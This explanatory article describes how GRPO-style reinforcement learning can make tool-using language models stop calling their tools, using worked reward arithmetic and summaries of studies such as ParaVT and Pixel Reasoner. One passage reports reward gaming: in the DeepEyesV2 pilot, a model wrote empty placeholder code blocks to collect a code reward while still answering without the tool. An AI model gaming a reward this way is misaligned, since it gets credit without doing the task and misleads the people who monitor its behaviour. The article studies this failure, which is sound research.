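# Why reinforcement learning can teach a model to skip its tools, and how this interacts with broken output formats

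## How reinforcement learning trains a model to call tools

A large language model generates only text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It cannot by itself run a program, search the web or look again at one minute of a film. Developers therefore give it tools, which are programs that other software runs when the model's text contains a request in an agreed format, known as a tool call. Common tools include search engines, code interpreters and functions that crop an image or a video.

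For some years developers taught models to call tools mostly through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce examples of good tool use. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues argued in *ToolRL* (2025) that models trained this way struggle with tools and situations that the examples do not cover. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training raises the probability of whatever the high-scoring attempts contained. This works well enough that many groups now train tool-using models with it, but sometimes the model stops calling its tools, or the tags that let software recognise a call break down. Researchers documented these failures mostly in 2025 and 2026, on open models of about 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

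### One rollout, from prompt to score

A rollout is one complete attempt at a prompt, including every tool call the model makes and every result it receives. *ParaVT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) trained a model to answer questions about long videos using a tool that crops out a stretch of the video for closer viewing. A rollout in this experiment includes the model's answer, any calls to the cropping tool, and their results.

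The model starts from a prompt that opens with standing instructions, called the system prompt, which list the available tools and specify the output format. The user's question comes next, along with an overview of the video made up of at most 64 still frames. In a ninety-minute football match, 64 evenly spaced frames are about 84 seconds apart, so a goal can easily fall between two of them.

The model then writes its reasoning between a pair of tags, which are short text markers that open and close a block. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the answer depends on when a person picks up a cup, and the model plans to examine the stretch from 1:20 to 2:30.

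The model then writes the tool call between a separate pair of tags. The call is a JSON object, a plain-text notation for named fields and their values. In the format that Qian and colleagues use, one field holds the tool's name and another its parameters; for the cropping tool, the main parameters are a start time and an end time. So far the model has only generated text. A program called a parser now scans the output for the opening tag, reads the fields up to the closing tag and passes them to the tool. If the closing tag is missing or the request is in another notation, the parser typically finds nothing to run, even if a human reader would understand the request. The parse rate is the share of attempted calls that are well formed enough to run.

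The software inserts the tool's output into the text, under a tag that marks it as an outside result, and the model continues from there. The model may call the tool again or give its answer between a final pair of tags. A scoring program extracts the answer, compares it with a reference answer and returns a number called the reward.

### The cold start

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in some rollouts. If a model never produces a working tool call, training has no successful tool use to reinforce. Developers therefore often begin with a cold start, a round of supervised fine-tuning on example traces of tool use.

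*LongVT* (2025), a predecessor of ParaVT with the same kind of cropping tool, reports that its base model's native tool calling was too weak for direct reinforcement learning. The model could not locate the relevant part of a long video and reasoned poorly over what the tool returned. Yang and colleagues' base model already supported a tool-call syntax but had not been trained to request several crops in a single turn. When they tried reinforcement learning on the unmodified model, it did not produce rollouts that a parser could read.

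The cold start trains the model to predict only its own part of the example traces. The tool results in those traces serve as context, so the model learns to issue calls and use what comes back without learning to invent results.

### Sampling at random, testing greedily

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a decoding method picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities, after adjusting them using a setting called the temperature, written τ. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens more strongly. For example, if there are only two possible tokens, one with a probability of 0.9 and the other with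 0.1, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 picks the less likely token about 4 percent of the time. A temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding, which never picks the less likely token.

Training needs this randomness because the algorithm learns by comparing several rollouts of the same prompt, and greedy decoding would produce the same rollout every time. Random sampling also lets the model find approaches it does not yet favour, such as cropping a less obvious part of the video. Evaluation measures what the model has learned, and greedy decoding gives a repeatable score without the noise of random sampling. Many studies, including ParaVT, therefore train at a temperature above zero and test at zero. The same model can behave quite differently in the two settings, since a token that appears regularly in training rollouts may never appear under greedy decoding.

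### From rewards to updates

Most of the work on these failures uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to train a model in mathematics. (A "policy" is the model viewed as a rule for choosing what comes next.) An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, compares a rollout's reward with the reward predicted by a second network, which is typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average reward of a group of rollouts sampled for the same prompt, so it doesn't need the second network.

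For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Take eight rollouts, three with a correct answer and a reward of 1, five with a wrong answer and a reward of 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been about +2.65: a rare success gets a stronger push than a common one. These figures use the population formula for the standard deviation, as Qian and colleagues do. Other implementations use a slightly different convention, and *OR Else* (2026) lists that choice, along with group size and the diversity of the rewards, among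 the things that affect how informative the estimate is.

The update then makes the tokens of a rollout with a positive advantage more likely and those of a rollout with a negative advantage less likely. To keep any single update from going too far, GRPO looks at the ratio ρ between a token's new probability and its probability when the rollout was sampled, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

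averaged over tokens and rollouts. The "clip" function holds the ratio between 1−ε and 1+ε. With ε at 0.2, the value in ParaVT, a token in a successful rollout brings no further gain once its probability has risen by a fifth. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

When all eight rollouts in a group earn the same reward, whether they all succeeded or all failed, each reward equals the mean. Every numerator in the advantage formula is then zero, so the model learns nothing from reward on that prompt. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

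Groups whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong are common when prompts are very easy or very hard. If each of eight rollouts has an independent chance p of being correct, the chance that all eight have the same result is p⁸ + (1−p)⁸. This is less than 1 percent for a prompt that the model gets right half the time, 43 percent at a success rate of 90 percent, and 66 percent at 95 percent. The problem also grows as the model improves. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the number of prompts with uniformly correct rollouts kept rising during training, so fewer prompts in each batch had any effect. It therefore samples extra prompts and discards those whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this narrows training to problems of medium difficulty, and proposes spending more rollouts on the hard prompts instead.

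The reward in these formulas is the total reward. If a developer scores both the answer and the output's format, a group of eight correct answers can still receive different totals because some have better-formatted tags. The model then learns about formatting tags from that group, but not about answering.

### How a tool call gets credit

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. It is popular because it is easy to set up and hard to dispute. The developer needs a list of questions with known answers, and no one has to judge the steps in between. But the reward doesn't directly measure whether those steps were good. *DeepSeekMath* describes an outcome-based form of GRPO in which every token in a rollout, in both the reasoning and the answer, receives the same advantage. Training therefore discourages a well-aimed crop if the model then misreads it, and reinforces a crop of the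 wrong minute if the model then guesses the right answer.

Over many rollouts some of this noise averages out, leaving the effect of the call on the answer. Suppose that four of eight rollouts call the tool and three of those are correct, while only one of the four that answer directly is correct. The mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5. The average advantage is +0.5 for rollouts with a call and −0.5 for those without, so the update favours calling. If two had been correct on each side, both averages would be zero and the update would not systematically favour either choice, even though individual rollouts would still have large advantages. The tool necessity is the gap between this model's chance of a correct answer on this prompt with the tool and its chance without it. Under a pure outcome reward, this gap is the only lasting source of credit for the decision to call.

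Developers can also score the calls themselves. Qian and colleagues compare each predicted call with a reference call and score it from −3 to 3, based on how well the tool name, parameter names and values match. The model then gets credit for a good call even if it uses the result badly. However, someone has to supply the correct call for each step, and that call is harder to define for a question about a long video, where several different crops might reveal the answer.

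### The ParaVT experiment

Yang and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters that takes text, images and video. Their system lets the model request several crops in one turn. During reinforcement learning, each request goes to a sub-agent, a fresh run of the same model with a different prompt. The sub-agent receives up to 16 frames from the requested window, at one frame per second, and returns a short written summary. Its instructions are the same for every question and do not include the question itself, so the summary may well leave out the detail needed to answer it. Training applies only to the main agent's text, but the sub-agents change too because they share its weights.

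The overview also takes one frame per second, up to its cap of 64, so on a clip of about a minute or less, a crop returns few if any moments that the overview missed. The tool is more useful on longer videos.

The cold start used about 97,000 samples. Roughly 30 percent contained tool use, and most of the rest were ordinary questions and answers about video. Yang and colleagues saved copies of the model at intervals and chose an early one, from step 500 of 1,500, because its outputs followed the required format most reliably under random sampling.

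The reinforcement learning pool for ParaVT contained 4,406 prompts: 1,606 open-ended questions, 1,600 multiple-choice questions and 1,200 requests to state when an event begins and ends. Screening had already removed 55 open-ended questions with long reference answers and 7 on which every trial rollout failed. The filter in *DAPO* is stricter because it also removes prompts on which every rollout succeeds. The model produced 8 rollouts per prompt at a temperature of 0.7. According to the ParaVT model card, the released model went through 54 steps of reinforcement learning. If every step used 56 rollouts, the number the paper logs for single steps, training covered 378 prompts, less than a tenth of the pool.

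The reward has an accuracy part and a format part, and the paper's modified version of GRPO adds further terms. The accuracy part is all or nothing for multiple-choice questions. For open-ended questions it depends on how many words the answer shares with the reference, and for timing questions on how much the predicted interval overlaps the true one, so a group of rollouts on these two types of question is less likely to tie exactly. The format part gives partial credit for structure. By default, the released code gives 0.2 for a reasoning block with some content, 0.3 for an opening answer tag, 0.2 for a closing answer tag, 0.3 for reasoning placed before the tool call, and 0.1 for tags in balanced pairs.

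Yang and colleagues ran the final tests on six video benchmarks, using greedy decoding and a 64-frame overview. In these tests, the tool returned each crop's frames directly to the model instead of the written summary that it returned elsewhere.

To follow the model during training, the experimenters tracked two numbers, both averaged over rollouts sampled at a temperature of 0.7. The first is the mean format reward. This differs from a parse rate, since a rollout with a reasoning block, a properly tagged answer and an unreadable tool call could still receive a reward of 0.7 under the scheme above. Its scale also changes whenever a format term is added or removed, so comparing runs with different reward schemes requires some care. The second is the tool-call rate, the mean number of tool calls per rollout. A rate of 0.2 could mean that one rollout in five makes a single call, or that one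 in twenty makes four.

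## Why skipping the tool can pay as well as using it

When a model can answer just as well from the material in its prompt, a reward for correct answers does not favour calling its tools. The model then learns to answer without them, a policy called the skip-tool shortcut.

### Two groups of eight rollouts

Suppose a model produces eight rollouts for one question about a video. It calls the cropping tool in four and answers directly in the other four. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If the overview frames already show most of what the model needs, it might answer correctly in three rollouts of each group. The mean reward is then 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.25/0.433, or +0.58, and each wrong one gets −0.75/0.433, or −1.73. The advantages in each group sum to zero, so the update doesn't favour calling the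 tool over skipping it.

In the earlier example, three of the four callers were correct but only one of the four skippers was. Each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1, so the callers total +2 and the skippers −2, which pushes the model towards using the tool.

The same sum works for any split. In a group of G rollouts, let n_c callers have accuracy p_c and n_s skippers have accuracy p_s, and let σ be the standard deviation of the rewards. The callers' advantages then add up to

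$$\frac{n_c\, n_s}{G}\cdot\frac{p_c - p_s}{\sigma}$$

and the skippers' add up to the same number with the opposite sign. The direction of the push depends only on which side is more accurate. Its size also depends on how evenly the group divides. The first fraction is 2 when four rollouts call and four skip, but only 0.875 when a single rollout calls, and zero when none does.

A model that has stopped using a tool tends to stay that way, even on prompts where the tool would be useful. If only one rollout in fifty contains a tool call, at least 85 percent of groups of eight rollouts contain none, and those groups provide no evidence of whether a call would have helped.

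### The collapse in ParaVT

Yang and colleagues saw their cold-started video model almost stop using tools when they trained it with plain GRPO, before adding their own modifications. The original Qwen3-VL model averaged 0.45 tool calls per rollout. The cold start raised this to 2.50 because the model was imitating traces full of tool calls. Under plain GRPO, the rate fell to near zero within 7 steps, and the paper reports an average of 0.02 for the run. If each step used 56 rollouts, the drop took about 400 rollouts on 49 prompts.

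Training accuracy meanwhile swung between 0.45 and 0.74. Each step covered only seven prompts, so these swings could reflect which questions came up, and they would hide a loss of a few points. The final tests are more informative. Of the six multiple-choice benchmark scores that Yang and colleagues report before and after plain GRPO, three rose and three fell, with changes between −0.5 and +1.3 points. The training that removed the tool calls therefore did little harm overall on these tests. However, the tests used greedy decoding, and the model may have called the tool more often in them than in training.

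Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the tied group described above. On many prompts the 64 overview frames are enough, so rollouts that call the tool and rollouts that skip it earn about the same reward. They call this the Tool Necessity Gap. Their set-up makes this explanation plausible, since a crop of a short clip returns few new frames and the sub-agents write their summaries without seeing the question. But the paper does not report separate accuracies for rollouts that called the tool and rollouts that skipped it, so the near-zero gap is an inference. The reward also had a format part, so equal accuracy would not guarantee equal reward.

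### Why tool use falls instead of drifting

An advantage of zero explains why training doesn't support tool use, but not why tool use falls. Without a systematic push, the tool-call rate should drift at random, rising in some runs and falling in others. A run that drifted close to zero would tend to get stuck there, but a drop from 2.50 to almost nothing in seven steps looks more like a push than random drift. Other groups have also seen tool use fall. *PyVision-RL* (Zhao, Lin et al., 2026) calls this "interaction collapse" and describes it as a frequent problem in training models that work with images and video. It therefore seems likely that calling the tool often earns less reward than skipping it, at least early in training, and there are several possible reasons for this.

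#### Calls that fail or run out of room

A tool call can go wrong in ways that a direct answer can't. The model may ask for the wrong stretch of video, write code that crashes, or reach its length limit before it answers. If one of the three correct callers in the tied group fails, two of four callers are correct, against three of four skippers. The callers' advantages then add up to −1.03 and the skippers' to +1.03, so a single failure turns a neutral group into one that discourages the tool.

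Tool calls that fail, or that the parser cannot read, can also cancel out a tool's real benefit. Suppose a tool raises accuracy from 60 to 75 percent when the call works. If the call fails in a fifth of the rollouts that use the tool, and those rollouts end in a wrong answer, overall accuracy for rollouts that use the tool is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent, the same as without it.

ParaVT limited each response to 2,048 new tokens. In one of the paper's examples, the model reasons at length, writes its tool call in the wrong notation, and its output ends before it gives an answer. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, point out that rollouts with tool calls are usually longer, so scoring every over-long rollout as a failure discourages tool use even when the call was sensible. They leave over-long rollouts out of the advantage calculation instead.

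#### Loss terms that favour short outputs

A common form of GRPO divides each rollout's contribution to the update by its length in tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) explains that this reinforces short correct answers more strongly per token than long ones, so training favours brevity among correct answers. Among wrong answers, training favours length, because longer answers get a weaker penalty per token.

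Tool calls make rollouts longer, so dividing by rollout length can weaken a push towards the tool. But it can't create a push against the tool as long as the callers have similar lengths to one another, and so do the skippers. Suppose each caller in the tied group writes 400 tokens and each skipper writes 100. At the token that opens the tool call, dividing by 400 shrinks the reinforcement from the three correct callers and the penalty from the wrong one by the same factor, so the total is still zero.

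*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) also finds that length bias has little effect in GRPO, where the contributions of successful and unsuccessful rollouts roughly balance. It finds a stronger bias in GSPO, a related algorithm that applies the clip to whole rollouts instead of single tokens. In GSPO, successful rollouts dominate the update, and responses keep getting shorter. Kim and colleagues still saw tool use fall from about 20 percent of rollouts to about 2 percent with a loss designed to reduce the preference for short outputs. Length bias may contribute to the decline in tool use in some runs, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

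#### Weak initial skill with the tool

A model usually has far more practice at answering questions directly than at using a new tool. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this imbalance central to their diagnosis in *Pixel Reasoner*. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model for images and video, two visual operations: zooming into part of an image and selecting frames from a video. They first taught the model to request these operations through a cold start on 7,500 example traces, 5,500 of which used the operations, and then trained it with reinforcement learning.

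The share of rollouts containing at least one operation fell from about 55 percent to zero in 240 training steps when the model had no extra incentive to use the operations. Su and colleagues also trained the original model with only a description of the operations in its prompt. It used them in about 20 percent of rollouts at first, and this share also fell to zero.

Su and colleagues call the cause a "learning trap". A model that is new to an operation often zooms into the wrong place or misreads the result, so rollouts with the operation earn less reward than rollouts that reason in text alone. Many training questions don't need the operation, so the model can avoid it and still earn the reward. As the model uses the operation less, it gets too little practice for its skill to catch up.

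On this account the advantage of calling is negative, which would explain a fall in tool use. Su and colleagues have some direct evidence for it. In a run where a bonus kept visual operations in use, rollouts with those operations were correct less often than text-only rollouts for much of the run. After about 200 steps the model began to benefit from the operations and used them much more, so its early trouble came at least partly from inexperience.

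GRPO compares rollouts of the same prompt, so only a gap within prompts can push the model away from a tool. If the reported averages pool different prompts, the comparison is weaker evidence, because part of the gap could arise from the model zooming in more often on harder questions. The rate of failed operations also can't establish how unreliable the calls were, because Su and colleagues attribute its low level in the collapsed runs to the model hardly using the operations.

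Another crop-and-zoom experiment supports the idea that a tool call can make an answer worse. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) separates the failures that calls correct from the harm that tool use causes. With a reward for only the final answer, training reduced the harm more reliably than it produced lasting gains from corrections. Qwen2.5-VL still got some benefit from its calls, however, so a model can learn to avoid the harm without giving up the tool.

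### The DeepEyesV2 pilot

In a pilot experiment for *DeepEyesV2*, Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-VL, without a cold start. The model's lack of skill was easier to see in this experiment. Its main tool was code. The model writes a Python program, and software runs it and returns the output, such as a cropped image or a measurement.

Early in training, the model occasionally tried to write Python, but its code was often buggy or failed to run. It gradually stopped writing code and instead reasoned briefly before answering directly. Buggy code gives the model nothing useful to reason from, so these attempts were unlikely to earn more reward than a direct answer.

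Hong and colleagues then added a reward for generating code. At first the model wrote working programs. Later it wrote exactly one block of code per question, usually containing only placeholder comments that did nothing. This let the model earn the extra reward and still answer as if it had no tool. The tool-call count in such a run would look normal, even though the model was effectively still skipping the tool.

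Hong and colleagues gave their final system a cold start, then trained it with a reward for accuracy and format only. Before reinforcement learning, the model used tools on most questions. The number of calls fell steadily during training but did not reach zero, and it still varied widely between rollouts. Hong and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to save its calls for questions that need them. They had also deliberately chosen training questions on which tool calls could help. They kept questions that the base model answered correctly at most twice in eight attempts, and reserved for reinforcement learning those it could solve with tools. The cold start and the choice of questions may each have kept the tool in use, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

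### How much the starting point matters

*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison between two models. One was rewarded only for accuracy and stayed near one tool call per question. The other was first rewarded directly for good tool use, then trained on the same questions with the same accuracy-only reward. It made about 3 to 5 calls per question throughout this second stage. So the same final reward can go with rare or frequent tool use, depending on what the model learned beforehand. However, the comparison doesn't show whether the first stage made the calls more useful or only made them a habit that the second stage had not yet undone.

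ParaVT seems to show the opposite. Yang and colleagues tried a stronger cold start, with 106,000 samples instead of 97,000 and more examples of several tool calls in one turn. The resulting model scored a point higher on VideoMME, a video benchmark, but made no tool calls throughout reinforcement learning. Part of their explanation is that the model could answer correctly without the tool, even on prompts where they had cut the number of overview frames.

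These results are consistent with each other if tool use depends on the model's skill with the tool compared with its skill at answering directly. A cold start can improve both, but if it improves direct answering more, calling the tool becomes less rewarding by comparison, even though the model has become better at it. Yang and colleagues list two other possible causes, less stable formatting and less exploration, but did not test the three separately.

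### Runs in which tool calls became more common

Outcome rewards do not always reduce tool use. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, gave a language model a calculator and trained it on Countdown, a puzzle where three or four given numbers must be combined to reach a target. For example, the model can make 44 from 99, 11, 46 and 48 with (99 − 11)/(48 − 46). The reward depended on the final expression, with no bonus for using the calculator. During training, the average number of calculator calls per rollout rose from below one to about one.

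The calls rose under RLOO, a different algorithm from ParaVT's. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. This difference alone would not make the model prefer the tool. In the tied group of eight, RLOO gives each correct rollout an advantage of 2/7 and each wrong one −6/7, so the callers' advantages still sum to zero.

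Xu and Wang also trained with GRPO, and both reward and tool use collapsed after about 30 steps. They blame the way GRPO scales advantages and its retention of groups with uniform rewards, which their DAPO run discarded. The GRPO run also used a lower sampling temperature than the other runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. This failure differs from the skip-tool shortcut, in which the model stops using the tool but continues to earn reward.

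The task probably explains more than the algorithm does. Language models often make arithmetic mistakes, and Xu and Wang found that calculation errors caused a substantial share of their model's wrong answers. A calculator removes these errors, and the model only has to write one short expression to get back one number. After 100 steps of RLOO, the version with the calculator solved 56.6 percent of 1,024 new puzzles on a single attempt, compared with 50.6 percent for the version without it. ParaVT's tool returns a written summary that may omit the relevant detail, and the model can often answer from the overview frames without it.

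Xu and Wang built their cold-start examples partly by adding a confirming calculator call to solutions that were already correct, so the model also learned to check answers it had already found. In their sample rollout for the puzzle above, the model works out that 88/2 = 44, writes "This works!" and only then calls the calculator. A model with this habit will make more calls as it solves more puzzles, even if the calls never change an answer. Suppose it calls the calculator in 90 percent of the rollouts that find a solution and in half of the others. If the share that find a solution rises from 36 to 57 percent, the rate rises from 0.64 to 0.73 calls per rollout, even though the habit hasn't changed. Xu and Wang attribute the rise they observed to reinforcement learning encouraging useful calls, which may be partly right. Measuring how much of the rise this explains would require comparing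 rollouts that had reached the same point in the solution, with and without the call.

The increase can also go well beyond what is useful. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with a reward for the final answer alone and reported that the number of tool calls grew steadily, eventually by 65 percent. They argue that such a reward encourages overuse because an unnecessary call doesn't lower the score as long as the answer is correct. When calling and skipping earn the same, as in the tied group, the reward doesn't stop tool use from growing or falling.

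Zeng and colleagues also compared models with and without tools on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems. They grouped the problems by how often each model solved them without tools. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, access to tools lowered accuracy from 97 to 92 percent on the problems it solved at least half the time, and raised it from 13 to 28 percent on the rest. If they used the same attempts to group the problems and to measure accuracy without tools, chance could explain some of this pattern, because lucky attempts would raise that accuracy in the easy group and unlucky ones would lower it in the hard group. But if even part of the difference is real, calling the same tool can have a negative advantage on easy prompts and a positive one on hard prompts, so the mix of prompts in the training set can determine whether a model learns to call it.

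## When skipping a tool is a mistake and when it is not

A tool call can correct a wrong answer, make no difference, or turn a right answer into a wrong one. Skipping the tool is a mistake only if the call would have corrected the answer. Otherwise, skipping it saves time and computing power, and it also avoids an error if the call would have made a right answer wrong. The outcome depends on the model as well as the question, since a small model may need a calculator for a multiplication that a larger one always gets right.

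Average accuracy can hide these differences. Suppose a model answers 100 questions without a tool and then again with it. If the tool corrects 12 wrong answers but makes 9 right ones wrong, accuracy rises by only 3 points. Calling the tool only on the 12 questions where it helps would raise accuracy by 12 points. A small average gap between calling and skipping therefore doesn't prove that the tool is useless, and a model that always skips it may miss the larger gain from selective use.

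### Measuring tool necessity

Measuring tool necessity means comparing a model's accuracy with and without the tool. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compares runs in which the model has no tool with runs in which it always uses one. Tool calls often helped where the model did poorly or moderately well alone, but they could lower performance where it already did well.

Other researchers judge whether a tool is necessary only by how the model does without it. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, ran each question ten times without tools at a temperature of 0.7 and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once. They then offered the tool and recorded whether the model called it under greedy decoding. They tested four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems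 and a search tool for 817 factual questions.

The models' choices disagreed with this measure on 26.5 to 54.0 percent of the arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 percent of the factual questions. On the arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B made an unnecessary calculator call 38.2 percent of the time and skipped a necessary one 3.5 percent of the time. Llama-3.2-3B made an unnecessary call on 15.0 percent of these problems and skipped a necessary one on 39.0 percent. On the factual questions, Qwen3-8B skipped necessary calls more often than it made unnecessary ones.

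Not every skipped call was a serious mistake. A model that gets a problem right 95 percent of the time still has a 40 percent chance of failing at least once in ten attempts. If it does, Cheng and colleagues' measure would count the tool as "necessary", even though the tool could raise accuracy on that problem by at most 5 percentage points. The measure also doesn't test whether the tool would have helped. A calculator very likely fixes a failed multiplication, but a web search may not settle a factual question.

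Models skipped some calls even though they had information about their own limits. Cheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers that could often predict from a model's internal activations whether it needed the tool. The researchers traced most of the mismatch between needing the tool and calling it to the step between this internal signal and the decision to call.

*AdaVDR* (2026) applies a stricter test to individual calls in a system that researches questions about videos. A call is necessary only if it retrieves useful information that the model cannot recover without it, so skipping a redundant call loses no useful information. When reinforcement learning gave no special weight to necessity, 45.4 percent of the calls on one benchmark were redundant by this test.

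A tool can also do harm even when the model doesn't call it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) uses 500 pairs of queries to test whether adding a related but unnecessary tool stops a model from answering questions it could answer without the tool. Some models correctly didn't call the tool but then declined to answer. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised the share of questions answered by up to 45.6 percentage points, but models then also used the tool less in some cases where they needed it. Other models call irrelevant tools. Zeng and colleagues found that leading models did this in about 20 percent of cases where every available tool was irrelevant, and the error rate reached 37.5 percent among open models.

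### What crop-and-zoom training changes

These measurements describe models at a single point in time, whereas *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* follows a tool's effects through training. The experimenters used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no earlier training with the crop-and-zoom tool, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had. Both models trained on about 15,000 image questions, roughly 80 percent of which involved high-resolution pictures, and were rewarded only for correct final answers. At regular intervals, the experimenters tested each model on six benchmarks with and without the tool.

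The accuracy without the tool serves as the measure of the model's intrinsic skill. The difference between the two accuracies then splits into four parts:

$$\text{gap} = \text{call gain} + \text{schema gain} - \text{call harm} - \text{schema harm}$$

Call gain is the share of all questions that the model gets wrong without the tool and right after calling it. Call harm is the share that it gets right without the tool and wrong after calling it. The schema terms cover answers that change when the tool is available but the model doesn't call it. (The schema is the description of the tool in the prompt.)

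Each part is a product of three probabilities. For call gain, these are the chance that the model fails without the tool, the chance that it calls the tool on such a question, and the chance that the call leads to a correct answer. If a model fails on 40 percent of questions without the tool, calls it on half of those, and gets a correct answer from a fifth of those calls, the call gain is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 4 points. More calls can raise call gain even if the model gets no better at using the tool, but they can also raise call harm.

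The results before and after training, in percent, were:

| | Qwen2.5-VL before | Qwen2.5-VL after | Qwen3-VL before | Qwen3-VL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 48.4 | 63.4 | 53.0 | 69.3 |
| Accuracy with the tool available | 41.9 | 65.4 | 61.2 | 74.2 |
| Calls that corrected an answer, among questions failed without the tool | 10 | 13 | 41 | 37 |
| Calls that spoiled an answer, among questions solved without the tool | 40 | 4 | 16 | 7 |

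Before training, using the tool lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score by about 6 points, so never using it would have been sensible. After training, the tool raised the score by 2 points. The tool helped Qwen3-VL from the start, but its benefit shrank from about 8 points to 5 during training because the model's score without the tool rose faster than its score with it. Never calling the tool would still have been a mistake for Qwen3-VL at the end of training.

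Most of the improvement therefore did not come from the tool. The paper adds up the size of the changes over the whole run and attributes 30 percent of the total to the tool for Qwen2.5-VL and 22 percent for Qwen3-VL. This total counts decreases as well as increases, so Qwen3-VL's 22 percent mostly reflects the tool's shrinking benefit.

The fall in spoiled answers is large compared with the uncertainty. For Qwen2.5-VL, the 95 percent confidence interval moved from 30–52 percent to 3–6 percent. The intervals for corrected answers overlap for both models. But as a model improves, the questions it still fails without the tool get harder, so a flat correction rate could hide some progress. The correction rate rose substantially on questions the models had failed at the start, but only a little on questions they still couldn't answer without the tool, which suggests that much of the rise came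 from better general skill.

The researchers also examined questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed without the tool both before and after training. On three benchmarks, the model still failed 370 of these with the tool available. It had skipped the tool on 271 of them, and reviewers judged that it should have called the tool in 82 of a sample of 100 skips. But only about 13 percent of the model's calls on questions it failed without the tool led to a correct answer. If the sample is typical and extra calls had succeeded at that rate, they would have corrected about 29 of the 370 failures. When the model did call the tool and still failed, it had usually cropped the wrong area or misused a good crop. For many of these questions, the model would have needed to use the tool better as well as more often.

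A correct answer after a call doesn't prove that the call helped, either. Human reviewers and a second AI model examined the cases where the trained models failed without the tool but succeeded after calling it. They agreed that the crop helped in 93 percent of Qwen3-VL's cases but only 63 percent of Qwen2.5-VL's.

Two further training runs tested how much these results depend on access to the tool and on the reward. In one, the models trained without the tool, and their final accuracy in tests without it was nearly the same as after training with it. Qwen2.5-VL reached 64.4 percent, compared with 63.6 percent after training with the tool, and Qwen3-VL reached 67.8 percent, compared with 68.1 percent. (The figures for training with the tool differ slightly from those in the table above because the paper reports them separately.) Qwen2.5-VL also almost stopped calling the tool when it was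 available, which reduced call harm but did not improve its choice of calls.

The other run added a bonus of 0.1 for a correct answer that included a tool call. Qwen2.5-VL then called the tool more often, both on questions it could already answer and on questions it couldn't. Call gain and call harm both rose, and calls became only slightly better at correcting failures. The bonus made little difference to Qwen3-VL.

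### A model that improves as its tool use disappears

Kim and colleagues studied a task on which a crop is only sometimes useful. They started from Mini-o3, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that already knew how to zoom into images repeatedly, and trained it on 1,200 questions about spatial relations, such as which of two objects is higher or which way a person is facing. They tested it on 3DSRBench, a set of 5,250 multiple-choice questions, and averaged accuracy over eight sampled answers to each. They compared five kinds of training:

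| Training | Share of rollouts with a call, start to end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | about 20% to 2% | 59.2% |
| Same reward, tools banned | 0% throughout | 58.1% |
| Bonus for correct answers with a call | about 20% to 100% | 59.9% |
| Entropy regularization | about 20% to 3% | 62.9% |
| Entropy regularization, tools banned | 0% throughout | 57.8% |

Mini-o3 scored 54.5 percent before this training, so plain training improved it by almost 5 points while its tool use nearly disappeared. The bonus brought back a tool call in every rollout but added only 0.7 points over plain training. Most of the extra calls must have been redundant, or their benefits and harms must have nearly cancelled out.

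The decline happened even though Kim and colleagues controlled for length bias by leaving out over-long rollouts and using a loss that does not favour short ones. They acknowledge that this result does not identify the cause.

#### Keeping the model's attempts varied

Entropy regularization rewards the model for spreading its probability over several possible next tokens. For one position in the text, the entropy is

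$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v)\,\log \pi(v)$$

where π(v) is the probability of token v. If only two tokens are possible, H is 0.33 when their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.69 when they are equal. Kim and colleagues averaged H over the tokens of each rollout and added it to the training objective with a weight of 0.03 × max(0.9 − H, 0), using the average for the current batch. At an average entropy of 0.5 the weight is 0.012, and at 0.9 or above the extra term vanishes. A fixed weight had worked badly in early trials. When it was too small it had little effect, and when it was too large the model mixed languages or repeated itself.

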